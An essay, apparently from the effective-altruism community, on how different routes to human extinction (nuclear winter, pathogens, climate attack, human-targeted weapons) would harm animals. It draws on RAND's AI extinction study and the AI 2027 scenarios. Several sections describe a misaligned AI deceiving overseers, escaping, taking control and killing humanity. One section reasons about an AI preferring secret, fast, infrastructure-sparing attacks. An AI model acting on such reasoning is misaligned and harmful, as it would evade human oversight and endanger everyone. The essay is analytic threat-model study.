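# How the Route to Human Extinction Determines Collateral Harm to Animals

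## The question, the routes and the ways of counting harm

Writers on artificial intelligence mostly treat human extinction as a question about people, asking how likely an AI system is to cause it and what might prevent it. But many ways of killing eight billion people would also unintentionally kill, starve or drive out other species. How many animals would suffer, and how badly, depends on the method. Smoke that dimmed the sun for years would leave deer and seabirds, as well as people, short of food. A disease that only humans could catch would not harm these wild animals, but it would leave hens locked in sheds with nobody to supply their water.

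Collateral harm is the death, suffering or habitat loss that an act aimed at humans causes to animals. A route is the physical means by which every human dies, not the reason for it. An AI that wanted people out of its way and an AI that obeyed a murderous owner might take the same route, and animals would then fare the same. No study seems to have compared how the routes would affect animals. The evidence has to come from climate models, past mass extinctions, wildlife disease and abandoned places, and we can only infer from these what would happen in a world without humans.

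### The four routes

Nuclear war kills people near its targets by blast, heat and radiation. It can also kill people far away if soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Climate scientists measure this soot injection in teragrams (1 Tg is a million tonnes). A large injection would cause years of dim light and cold, known as nuclear winter. Animals in the cities would burn too, and many more animals would go hungry afterwards because plants and algae would grow less.

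A pathogen released to kill people may also infect other species. The harm to animals depends almost entirely on its host range, which is the set of species it can infect, and on how often the infection kills in each of those species.

An AI could also attack the conditions people live under, by forcing the climate far out of its present range or wrecking the ecosystems that supply food and clean water. Such an attack would work by damaging the living world, and other animals depend on the same conditions as people do.

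Quiet targeted extinction kills only humans and does not directly affect other species or the physical environment. Possible means include a germ that only humans can catch and small machines that hunt people individually. The disappearance of people would still have indirect effects, first on kept animals: farmed animals, farmed fish, pets, and laboratory and zoo animals, all of which depend on people for food, water or air.

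Whether any of these routes could kill every human, even on remote islands, is a separate question. A real catastrophe might well combine several routes.

### Where the question came from

A writer called JoA did much to raise the question on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited means. In *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, which JoA describes as a rough draft, JoA reviewed what effective altruists had written about animals and extinction, and complained that it often conflates risks to humanity with risks to all sentient life. A sufficiently violent cosmic event would end all sentient life, and JoA reads the scenarios of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, as ending all animal sentience too. Other causes would kill all humans but leave many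 wild animals alive. JoA had asked acquaintances in AI safety what share of the catastrophes that researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have in mind would end all sentient life, but had no estimate to report.

JoA puts the neglect down partly to larger stakes elsewhere. Space colonisation and digital minds could involve so many more beings that the animals on one planet look minor beside them, and JoA agrees that these considerations probably do outweigh the rest. Many writers also assume that a misaligned AI would hurt humans and animals alike, in which case there is nothing to tell apart. When someone does ask what becomes of animals after human extinction, the discussion, in JoA's experience, rarely gets past the remark that wild animals will go on suffering for millennia. (After publishing, JoA found a closer predecessor, a 2023 Forum post by utilistrutil on wild animal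 welfare in scenarios of AI doom.)

JoA is mainly interested in the long aftermath, including whether wild populations would grow and whether another technological species might arise and start farming. The post lists likely causes of a world without human control, among them nuclear war, engineered disease, collapse from a lack of energy, and an AI that kills or disempowers people but cannot sustain itself. It does not cover how each of these would change the world that animals inherit. That question follows naturally from separating "no humans" from "no sentient life", because how much other sentient life survives depends on the route.

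JoA sets aside the case in which an AI stays in charge of the planet, because an AI that took over the Earth's resources and did not recreate biological life would end all animal welfare, good and bad. How it killed the humans would then make little difference to the animals, except in how soon and how painfully they died. The route to human extinction therefore matters most when animals continue to exist afterwards.

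This inquiry can improve estimates of what people gain by preventing extinction, on a view that gives animals some weight. JoA concedes that the subject is otherwise almost intractable, because nobody will be there to act on the answer, and adds that even a finding favourable to extinction should not much affect anyone's priorities.

### How many animals are alive now

Any estimate of harm starts from the animals that exist. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is the broadest survey, combining hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every major group of living things. It measures mass in carbon because carbon content does not vary with how much water a body holds. Animals account for about 2 billion of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in all living things. A mammal's live weight is roughly six times its carbon content.

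Three later surveys cover particular groups in more detail. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, collected global population reports for 392 species of land mammal and used them to train a statistical model, which estimated the populations of 4,413 more species from traits such as body mass, range and diet. They left out the house mouse and the black and brown rats, which live at high densities around people. Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell (2021), in *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species*, used 724 species with good expert population figures to work out how those figures related to the sightings that amateur birdwatchers log on the website eBird, then applied that relation to the other species. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, gathered some 7,000 measurements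 of land arthropods (insects, spiders, mites and their relatives) from about 500 sites and multiplied the average density in each type of habitat by that habitat's area.

*The global biomass of wild mammals*, by Greenspoon's team, reports mammals chiefly by weight, but a Forum linkpost to the paper found about 55.8 billion bats and 25.9 billion rodents in the underlying data. Bats make up two-thirds of all individual wild land mammals, which implies a total of a little over 80 billion. Our World in Data, a website of research and charts, puts the combined live weight of poultry and wild birds at about 47 million tonnes, 71 per cent of it poultry. If farmed birds weigh one to two kilograms on average, an assumption made here only to get the order of magnitude, there are between 17 and 33 billion of them.

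| Group | Alive at any one time | Biomass (million tonnes of carbon) | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | about 80 billion | 3 | live weight 13–38 Mt, best estimate 22 Mt; headcount weaker | Greenspoon and colleagues |
| Wild marine mammals | far fewer than on land | 7 | live weight 20–80 Mt, best estimate 39 Mt | Greenspoon and colleagues |
| Wild birds | about 50 billion (median) | 2 | mean estimate 428 billion | Callaghan and colleagues; Bar-On and colleagues |
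| Fish | mass only | 700 | about fivefold, the figure for all animals together | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Soil insects | under 5 × 10¹⁷ | about 70 | about twofold | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Soil mites and springtails | about 10¹⁹ | about 20 | about twofold | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Arthropods above ground | few beside those in soil | 25 | 10–50, perhaps up to 100 | Rosenberg and colleagues |
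| Marine arthropods, such as krill | mass only | 1,000 | about fivefold, as for fish | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Nematodes (roundworms) | more than any other animal group | 20 | about fivefold, as for fish | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Farmed land mammals | mass only | 105 | probably lower than for wild mammals | Greenspoon and colleagues |
| Poultry | perhaps 17–33 billion | 5 | headcount depends on the assumed weight of a bird | Bar-On and colleagues; Our World in Data |
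| Farmed fish | no separate estimate | no separate estimate | unknown | |

Measuring animals by weight gives quite a different picture from counting them. Farmed mammals outweigh wild land mammals by nearly thirty to one, with cattle alone at about 420 million tonnes of live weight. Domestic dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined. By number, wild land mammals are mostly bats and rodents, and species under a kilogram account for more than 95 per cent of the individuals but a fifth of the mass. A catastrophe that killed large grazing animals and spared small burrowing ones would therefore look much worse by weight than by number.

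Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Livestock have owners who count them, and according to the linkpost, the livestock headcounts behind the mammal survey come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The ecologist Luca Santini and two co-authors challenged the wild mammal total. They proposed multiplying locally measured densities by the size of each species' range, which gives 55 million tonnes for only 158 species, more than double the original total for all wild mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al.*, answered that ecologists tend to measure density where a species is common, so the method applies a local peak to a whole continent. By that method, eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia by twenty to one, and there would be ten times the accepted number of blue wildebeest. The reply seems right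 for large, closely watched animals, but it does less to settle how many bats there are, since hardly anyone has global counts for them and they make up most of the wild mammal headcount.

The estimate of bird numbers has a wide spread. Callaghan and colleagues use the median, 50 billion, as their midpoint, but the mean of the same distribution is more than eight times higher because the distribution has a long upper tail. An earlier estimate by Gaston and Blackburn, of 200 to 400 billion, falls between the two. Arthropod estimates may be biased because people sample more in rich countries and in seasons when the animals are abundant. Data on arthropods above ground are even scarcer, and Rosenberg and colleagues found only two studies that measured the mass per unit area of whole communities of tree-dwelling arthropods in tropical forest. For fish, Bar-On and colleagues note that recent sampling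 has often changed estimates by a factor of ten or more.

Bar-On's summary does not list farmed fish separately. This omission is a problem because farmed fish depend on people as completely as hens do. According to JoA, fish and insect farming are also likely to expand rapidly in the coming decades, so a count of kept animals made today could be very inaccurate by the time of any catastrophe.

### Four measures of harm

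With a baseline in hand one can ask how much worse one catastrophe is for animals than another, and at this point a choice of measure becomes unavoidable. Excess deaths are the deaths above those that would have occurred in the same period without the catastrophe:

E(T) = D₁(T) − D₀(T)

D₁(T) is the number of animals that die within a period of length T if the catastrophe happens, and D₀(T) is the number that would have died in that period without it. Subtracting D₀(T) matters much more for animals than for people because ordinary death rates in the wild are high. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, points out that in many species most individuals die before adulthood.

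Suffering while dying depends on how many animals suffer, for how long, and how intensely. In a hypothetical example, a blast kills 10,000 birds in one second each, while a famine kills 1,000 over twenty days. The blast causes ten times as many deaths, but the famine causes 20,000 bird-days of dying, compared with less than three bird-hours for the blast. A full calculation would also subtract the suffering from the deaths these birds would otherwise have had later, from predators, cold or disease, which are usually painful too. Intensity is the hardest part to measure, because nobody has a unit for it that works across species as different as hens and herring. On some moral views, these quantities shouldn't be multiplied at all. JoA mentions painism, which holds that pain can't be added up across individuals, so the worst experience of a single animal matters and the number of animals does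 not.

Species lost is the number of species with no living members left. It depends little on the number of deaths. Callaghan and colleagues estimate that 1,180 bird species, 12 per cent of those they studied, have fewer than 5,000 individuals each. Wiping out all of these species would kill fewer than 6 million birds, about one in 8,500 of the world's birds on the median estimate. Killing half the world's 1.6 billion house sparrows would cause 800 million deaths but no extinctions.

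Animal-years are the number of animals alive multiplied by the years they live. To get the number lost, take the population that would have existed in each year, subtract the population that does exist, and add up the differences:

A(T) = Σ [N₀(t) − N₁(t)], for t = 1 to T

N₀(t) is the average number alive during year t without the catastrophe, and N₁(t) is the average number alive with it. A negative result means a gain, which could happen where people have held a population down. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), the total weight of wild mammals was about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s and has since fallen by more than half. If they recovered in a world without people, the sum could be a loss at first and later become a gain. The formula does not measure whether an extra year of wild life is good for the animal, so people who think such lives contain more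 misery than pleasure would reverse the sign of the result.

### Mice and elephants

An invented example shows how far excess deaths and animal-years can diverge. A disaster strikes 1,000 mice, of which 900 would have died within a year anyway, and 1,000 elephants, of which 50 would have. By the end of the year, 950 of each are dead, so the disaster has added 50 deaths among the mice and 900 among the elephants. Measured by excess deaths, it was eighteen times worse for the elephants, although the same number of each species survived.

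The subtraction understates the harm to mice for two reasons. Most of the mice that the disaster killed would have died later that year anyway, so they cancel out, even though each lost the weeks or months it had left. The subtraction also leaves out the young that the dead mice would have had. In an undisturbed population, births would have made up for deaths, so the field would have held about a thousand mice all year, though not always the same ones.

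Animal-years capture both losses. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 950 deaths in each group happen on the first day, that the survivors live out the year without breeding, and that an undisturbed population would have held steady at a thousand. Each group is then 950 animals short for a full year, a loss of 950 mouse-years and 950 elephant-years, so the eighteenfold difference disappears. If numbers then recover steadily, mice that take one further year lose 1,425 mouse-years in total, and elephants that take sixty lose 29,450 elephant-years. Elephants may therefore still fare worse, but because they recover slowly, which is a real difference between the two disasters. The eighteenfold gap in excess deaths came only from how soon the victims would have died anyway.

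Excess deaths have a stranger flaw when a species goes extinct, because the running total falls every year after the animals are gone. If all 1,000 mice die in the first year, excess deaths for that year are 100. In the second year 900 mice would normally have died, but none are left to die, so the running total drops to minus 800. After ten years it is minus 8,000, which counts the extinction as a net saving of 8,000 lives. The elephants' total starts at 950 and falls by 50 a year, reaching zero after twenty years. Yet each group loses 10,000 animal-years over the first ten years. Excess deaths make sense only over a short, stated period, and they are close to useless for a species that never comes back.

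Population counts can mislead about short-lived animals even before any disaster. In *Counting animals*, the Forum users abrahamrowe and mal_graham (2026) criticise ranking animals by how many are alive at one moment. Their example is the claim that ants must be a higher priority than wild Pacific salmon because there are 20 quadrillion ants and about 500 million salmon. Such a count doesn't show how many animals are born and die in a year, which can differ enormously between species with equal populations, as it does for the mice and elephants. Animal-years also don't show how many individuals are involved. A thousand mouse-years may be a year each for a thousand mice or a month each for twelve thousand, and the difference matters to anyone who cares about the number of deaths or the share of each life spent in early hunger.

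Both formulas depend heavily on T, the length of the period. JoA cites an estimate that the Earth could stay habitable for animals for hundreds of millions of years. Over that long a period, even a few years in which most animals died would be a tiny fraction of the total, and the result would depend mainly on whether populations afterwards settled higher or lower than before. Over five years, it would depend almost entirely on the killing itself. The choice of measure and period can therefore change how the routes rank.

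### Which animals count

Every one of these measures except species lost depends on which animals can suffer or have lives that go well or badly for them, which researchers dispute. If only vertebrates and a few large invertebrates such as octopuses are sentient, JoA suggests, the suffering that humans cause could dominate the total, and farmed animals and fish become central to any account of extinction. If insects are sentient too, their numbers shift the balance. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ground-dwelling ants, a million for every wild bird on the median estimate.

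Mites and springtails add about 10¹⁹ more, ten times the 10¹⁸ sentient animals that JoA takes from the higher published estimates, which leave out mites and nematodes. If creatures that small have experiences worth counting, soil and sea invertebrates make up nearly all of any total, and mammals and birds barely affect it. JoA found no good estimates of whether the numbers of such small animals rise or fall as the human population grows, so even the direction of the effect is unknown for the largest group.

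## Which routes could kill every human

Each of the four routes could kill a great many people, but far fewer versions of them could kill everyone. Those versions may harm animals much more than the wars and warming that scientists usually model, so any comparison of the routes has to start from how severe each must be to kill every human.

Forecasts of "doom" from AI do little to show which routes could kill every human, because a single probability doesn't show how the deaths would happen. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such figures also mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human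 control over society, which many people might survive.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of society that left survivors.

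RAND researchers examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too scattered for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Even the worst choice of targets would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The report is firmer than Vermeer's "probably". The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a trade-press article, quotes it as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints". This finding applies to today's arsenals, and there were more than five times as many warheads at the height of the Cold War.

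Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to spare no more than one person in two million. The team thought pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and an AI would have to reach those people some other way. Vermeer calls this a plausible extinction threat. In the report, the team said only that they could not rule extinction out, because they could not determine whether it was likely.

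Ordinary global warming would not kill every human, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. However, some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the RAND team concluded that deliberately releasing enough of them could leave humans nowhere to live. They called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, although they were unsure what an AI would contribute. This scenario, which came closest to disproving the hypothesis, would also overheat other animals.

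In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things. It would need to have extinction as an objective, since none of the scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or factories. It would need to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped. It would also need to keep running without human maintainers, because some people would survive the first attack and the AI would have to act again to kill them.

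### An AI that is already in control

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three kinds of attack that RAND examined, and thought it unwise to predict the plans of something much smarter than oneself. Its main objection was that RAND had overlooked how power usually changes hands. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they mean to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants.

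An AI might likewise win control after killing few people, perhaps using propaganda and hired workers. It could then cause human extinction by any means and over any timespan. A commenter defending the argument added that the AI would not need to hurry, because humans would probably never regain control.

Some commenters objected that the Observatory offered no concrete strategy, that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the reply changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that might cause extinction. The last objection is partly fair. RAND asked whether particular weapons could kill everyone, and the surrender of the Netherlands has no bearing on that. The Dutch example shows that control can be easy to win, but the occupiers did not then kill the whole population, so it doesn't show what an AI would do after taking control.

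Still, an AI that had taken control would avoid most of the obstacles that RAND identified. The hardest was reaching communities that hid, but an AI with no opponents could search for them for decades. It would no longer need to deceive anyone, and it would already control the physical systems it needed. Only two of RAND's requirements would remain, the objective of causing extinction and the ability to run without human help. RAND's conclusion therefore holds up reasonably well for a sudden attack while people still govern the world, but poorly once an AI has taken control.

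The harm to animals depends on which weapon an AI would use, and that is not necessarily the strongest one. An AI in a hurry might have to use whatever was powerful enough, however much else it destroyed. One with centuries to spare could kill only humans, or could slowly wreck the climate with no one to stop it. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it. The same is true of any guess about which of these an AI would prefer.

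### Why a physical disaster would have to be extreme

If humans are very hard to wipe out, as RAND suggests, any physical disaster that killed them all would have to be exceptionally severe, which is a grim prospect for other species. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly article, sets out the conditions for extinction. The catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

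This is a selection effect. Let s be the severity of a disaster and X the event that it kills every human. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a disaster had severity s, given that nobody survived it, is

P(s | X) = P(X | s) × P(s) / P(X)

Severe disasters are rare, so P(s) is small for them, but P(X | s) can be so much larger that they account for nearly all extinctions. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 possible disasters, 900 are moderate, 90 are severe and 10 are extreme. Moderate disasters never kill everyone, severe ones do so one time in a hundred, and extreme ones do so half the time. On average, 0.9 severe disasters and 5 extreme ones would cause human extinction. Extreme disasters are 1 per cent of the disasters but cause about 85 per cent of the extinctions, so the harm that a typical disaster does to animals would be a very poor guide to the harm from one that killed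 every human.

An exchange on the EA Forum applied this reasoning to asteroids. In *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, Robert Harling (2020) asked how different disasters would affect the chance of intelligent life evolving again. He imagined that an asteroid larger than the one thought to have killed the dinosaurs left 1 per cent of humans alive and no other land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. He assumed that humanity would then almost certainly die out.

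Carl Shulman, who researches threats to humanity's survival, disagreed in a comment. One per cent of humanity is 78 million people, more than lived in the Roman Empire, and they would have modern farming knowledge and large leftover stores. Crocodiles and our ancestors survived the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs without any technology, and people today have food reserves and can produce some food without sunlight. Shulman thought human extinction quite unlikely even then, and expected that an impact bad enough to cause it would also wipe out a great many other species. Harling accepted that killing 99 per cent of people was probably not enough to cause extinction, but pointed out that large land mammals had fared very badly in the earlier impact, so humans would need their technology to do better.

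Harling's point affects which animals the argument covers. Humans are large and warm-blooded and need a lot of food, and their advantage in a long famine comes from their ability to store food, make things and plan. A famine that killed every human would probably also kill most large mammals and birds, which need a lot of food and can't stockpile it as humans do. It would not necessarily kill soil mites, animals that can lie dormant, or creatures around deep-sea vents. The selection argument therefore supports very heavy losses among animals with needs like ours, but not the end of all animal life.

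A hostile AI, unlike an asteroid, might interfere with a rescue by cutting off transport, seizing food stores or stopping governments from working together. People would then be less resilient than they are in studies of natural disasters, and a milder famine might be enough to kill them. No one knows how much milder, but the selection effect must be weaker when an attacker is preventing people from using their advantages.

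With that allowance, the argument matters most for nuclear war. Climate scientists mostly model wars that some people would survive. If RAND is right that even the full present arsenal would leave survivors, a nuclear war that by itself killed everyone would have to be worse than those wars, with a darker and longer winter. The animal losses in the published models would then be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. The same applies to warming, because a climate that left people no refuge at either pole would be far outside the range most wildlife studies consider.

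The argument fails when the cause of death is specific to humans, such as a germ that infects only people. It assumes that people and animals suffer from the same cold, heat or hunger, so anything severe enough to kill every human must also be dreadful for other species. Killing 100 per cent of humans rather than 99 per cent would take a more infectious germ or a longer pursuit of survivors, but neither would deprive a deer of food. *Not all x-risk is the same*, another Forum post, separates existential risks limited to humans from those that extend to life on Earth and those without any such limit. Its example of a world without humans begins with an engineered pandemic.

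A disease that infects many species falls somewhere between the two cases, because we could infer little about its host range from the death of every human.

### Reasons to choose one route over another

An AI that could choose its route would have practical reasons to prefer some routes, and might not consider harm to animals at all. One reason is secrecy. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on Substack, points out that an attacker has little opportunity to rehearse, so a weapon meant to kill billions might kill only hundreds of millions. People might also detect any of the many steps in an attack and respond. A failed attempt would be worse for the AI than no attempt, because humans would then know they had an enemy.

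The need for secrecy is a major obstacle to deliberately heating the planet, because RAND's scenario requires large-scale manufacturing and people would have to overlook both the work and its effects. It is a smaller obstacle to an attack that needs only small-scale preparations, and secrecy would hardly matter if the AI were already in control.

A quick attack would leave people less time to isolate themselves or to shut down the AI's computers. Nuclear weapons kill their first victims almost immediately, but the famine afterwards could last for years, during which survivors might attack any remaining hardware. Severe warming would take even longer. An AI that humans could still defeat would therefore have a reason to prefer a disease or a direct attack on people.

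The AI would also have to stay switched on, which would require power stations, factories and chips that people currently run and repair. RAND researchers expected that a pandemic which killed enough people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI now relies on. An AI could avoid this only by replacing its human workforce first, most obviously with robots. In another paper, RAND researchers warned policymakers that a single software update could one day put a hostile AI in control of millions of robots.

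Even with robots to maintain them, the machines have to survive the attack. Nuclear war would burn the cities where many factories and power lines are, and the smoke would dim the sunlight reaching solar panels. Extreme heat would make computers harder to cool. A disease that killed people, or machines that hunted them, would not destroy the equipment.

All three considerations favour killing people without damaging much else, so an AI that didn't care about animals might still spare most wild ones by accident. This is only a weak reason for optimism. An AI that expected people to shut it down within days might use any weapon it could get. A person who used an AI to end the world would not care about keeping the chips running. And an AI that wanted to protect infrastructure would not protect nature for the same reason, because data centres don't need most ecosystems to run.

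These considerations also assume that humans can resist effectively. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book was reviewed in Lawfare, compare a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. If they are right about the gap, the AI would have little need for secrecy or speed, and its route would be much harder to infer.

### Published takeover scenarios

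*AI 2027*, the best-known detailed scenario, largely fits this reasoning. It is a forecast in the form of a story, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues. The story has two endings, and everyone dies in the one where American leaders keep racing China instead of slowing down.

In that branch of *AI 2027*, a misaligned system called Agent-4 does not try to break out of its data centre. It has little to gain from a fight, because people give it more responsibility and let it design its successor as long as it appears trustworthy. It gives the successor the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which includes gathering resources and eliminating threats. Humans then hand over more and more power, and their trust grows with each week that passes without treachery.

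In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 kills all humans in 2030. It first spends about three months expanding around them, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, but eventually humans become too much of an impediment. The AI then releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Most people die within hours of each other, and drones kill the few survivors in places such as bunkers and submarines.

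The attack is secret and fast, and it leaves the machines intact. By then, the AI also has an industrial base that doesn't need people. The story says little about what happens to animals, but the order of events matters for them. Prairie and polar animals lose their habitat to construction before the attack begins. Because the construction is not aimed at humans, this damage is not collateral harm in the sense used here. Even a disease that infected only humans would not bring the prairie back. The story comes close to the case that JoA sets aside, in which an AI keeps the planet for itself.

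The authors compare guessing such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to this version of events. The ending is therefore good evidence of what some informed people find plausible, but not of how likely any route is.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the scenario's ending. He thought the biological attack was far from certain to work as described, and asked what would happen if the defenders also had very powerful AI. Good defences would leave more survivors. An attacker that still tried to kill everyone would then face a longer campaign and might turn to more destructive weapons, so better protection for humans could make the attack worse for animals.

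In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an AI called Agent-4 escapes and allies itself with a Chinese system called Deep-2, while a third AI, Elara-3, stays loyal to people. Agent-4 considers killing all humans, completely disempowering them, or striking a deal with them. The two misaligned systems gain influence over weapons in several countries and prepare biological weapons, but they estimate only a 10 per cent chance of a successful takeover, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other.

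When the United States declines to escalate a conflict, they settle. They care little for Earth and agree to leave it alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Humanity survives, and no extinction attack harms animals.

In this scenario, a rival strong enough to make victory unlikely affects whether an AI attacks, as well as which weapon it would use. But the peace is fragile. Before the settlement, Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to American AI development, and Kokotajlo acknowledges in his comments on the scenario that there might really have been a third world war. The war the AIs wanted would probably have involved nuclear weapons, even though a patient AI acting alone would have good reasons to avoid them.

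### A first blow and then a pursuit

Such a war would have been a mixed route, and so is the ending of *AI 2027*, in which a disease is followed by drones. RAND's researchers studied their three scenarios separately, but thought a capable attacker might realistically combine several methods. The Sociable reports that they noted a disease might not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear strikes targeted surviving population centres. Survivors without a working society would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity might die out later even if nobody attacked it again.

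Mixed routes weaken the selection argument. A nuclear war that has to kill everyone by itself must be extraordinarily severe, but one that only has to break up governments and armies could be the size of wars that climate scientists have already modelled. Animals would then face a nuclear winter that was still terrible but less extreme, plus whatever the attacker did next. We could not infer the severity of the physical disaster from the human death toll alone.

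A route that combines successive attacks could cause fewer animal deaths, but more extinctions, than the total if each attack happened separately. The second attack can't kill animals that died in the first, which lowers the combined number of deaths. But the first may leave a species with so few members that a second, smaller shock wipes it out.

The harm to animals would depend largely on how the attacker pursued the survivors. If the first attack killed 99.9 per cent of people, 8 million would remain, many of them probably on islands, in deep forest or in other remote places where wild animals are relatively plentiful. Machines that could identify and kill individual people might do little harm to nearby animals. An attacker that couldn't find people individually might instead destroy the land that fed or sheltered them, and killing the last few million people could then harm wildlife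 more than killing the first eight billion. An AI that already controlled the world would have less reason to do this, because it would have time to keep searching.

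## Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Most of the animals killed by a nuclear winter would starve, far from any explosion. How many starved would depend mainly on how much smoke reached the stratosphere, which scientists have disputed since the 1980s.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by the National Academies, is the broadest review of the evidence. The National Academies advise the US government on science, and Congress asked them to study all the environmental effects except fallout. Their committee ran no simulations of its own. It traced the effects of the explosions through fires, smoke, climate and ecosystems to human society, and warned that uncertainty accumulates at every step. Animals come near the end of that chain. The chapter on ecosystems is mostly about plants and plankton, so most conclusions about animals are inferred from how much food they would have.

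### Harm near the targets

The heat from a nuclear explosion can cause burns and start fires kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If each of the 2,000 warheads in the committee's largest scenario burned 100 square kilometres, an illustrative figure, the fires would cover 200,000 square kilometres, a little over 0.1 per cent of the world's land. Pets, pigeons, rats and farm animals on the edges of cities would burn, suffocate or lie injured under rubble. But the great majority of wild land animals live outside the area that would burn.

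Fallout would reach further. Explosions at or near the ground drop highly radioactive debris within a day, and finer particles drift around the world. In CISAC's lecture announcement *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, says that explosions could kill ten times as many people as fallout. Environmental damage and social breakdown together could kill ten times as many as the explosions. The ratio of explosion deaths to fallout deaths may not hold for animals, since people are concentrated in the cities where bombs fall and can shelter indoors from fallout. The wildlife around Chernobyl provides better evidence of how prolonged exposure to radiation affects animals.

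Rain would pollute rivers and lakes near the fires by washing ash, soil and contaminants into them. Nobody has modelled this for a nuclear war, so the National Academies reasoned from wildfires and volcanoes. Burned land has leaked 250 to 400 times as much nitrogen and phosphorus as before the fire, which can feed toxic algae. The eruption of Mount St Helens in 1980 permanently changed nearby waterways, yet biodiversity showed little lasting change after five years. It presumably helped that animals could move back in from healthy areas nearby, but a nuclear winter would damage those areas too.

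### From burning cities to a dim sky

Rain and contact with the ground clear smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere can stay up for years, because it is above the rain and because air there gets warmer with height, which hinders vertical mixing. City smoke is more likely to get that high if separate fires merge into a firestorm with a strong rising column of hot air.

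Soot can also lift itself by absorbing sunlight and warming the air around it, which then rises. In August 2017, thunderclouds above wildfires in British Columbia carried smoke to about 12 kilometres. The smoke climbed to 23 kilometres within two months, and satellites could still detect it after eight months. *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) describes work by Pengfei Yu and colleagues, who found that only soot could explain the rapid rise, although it made up just 2 per cent of the smoke's mass.

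Once aloft, the smoke would spread around the world and block sunlight. In a simulation by Harrison and colleagues (2022), cited by the National Academies, the worst case is an injection of 150 Tg of soot. It cuts visible light, the only part of sunlight that plants use, from a global average of 62 watts per square metre to 25 in the following year, a loss of 60 per cent. Recovery takes about ten years.

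Coupe and colleagues (2021), also cited by the committee, simulated wars of several sizes and their effects on the eastern equatorial Pacific, one of the most productive parts of the ocean. The light figures in the table are annual averages one to two years after the war.

| Soot injection (Tg) | Usable light (W/m²) | Growth of algae (grams of carbon per m² per year) | Years until light recovers |
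|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 245 | – |
| 27.3 | 62 | 185 | 6 |
| 46.8 | 52 | 175 | 8 |
| 150 | 35 | 125 | 10 |

Each extra tonne of soot does less harm than the one before. Some of this is simple optics, since smoke can only block light that other smoke has let through. If every teragram removed the same fraction of the remaining light, the light left after an injection of S teragrams would be

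L(S) = L₀ e^(−kS)

The two smaller wars imply a k of about 0.0085 per teragram, so 150 Tg of soot should leave about 22 watts per square metre of sunlight, but 35 remained in the model. Thick smoke therefore blocks less light per tonne than this formula predicts, perhaps because its particles clump together and fall out sooner. A war that injected much more than 150 Tg would harm animals more, but not in proportion to its soot.

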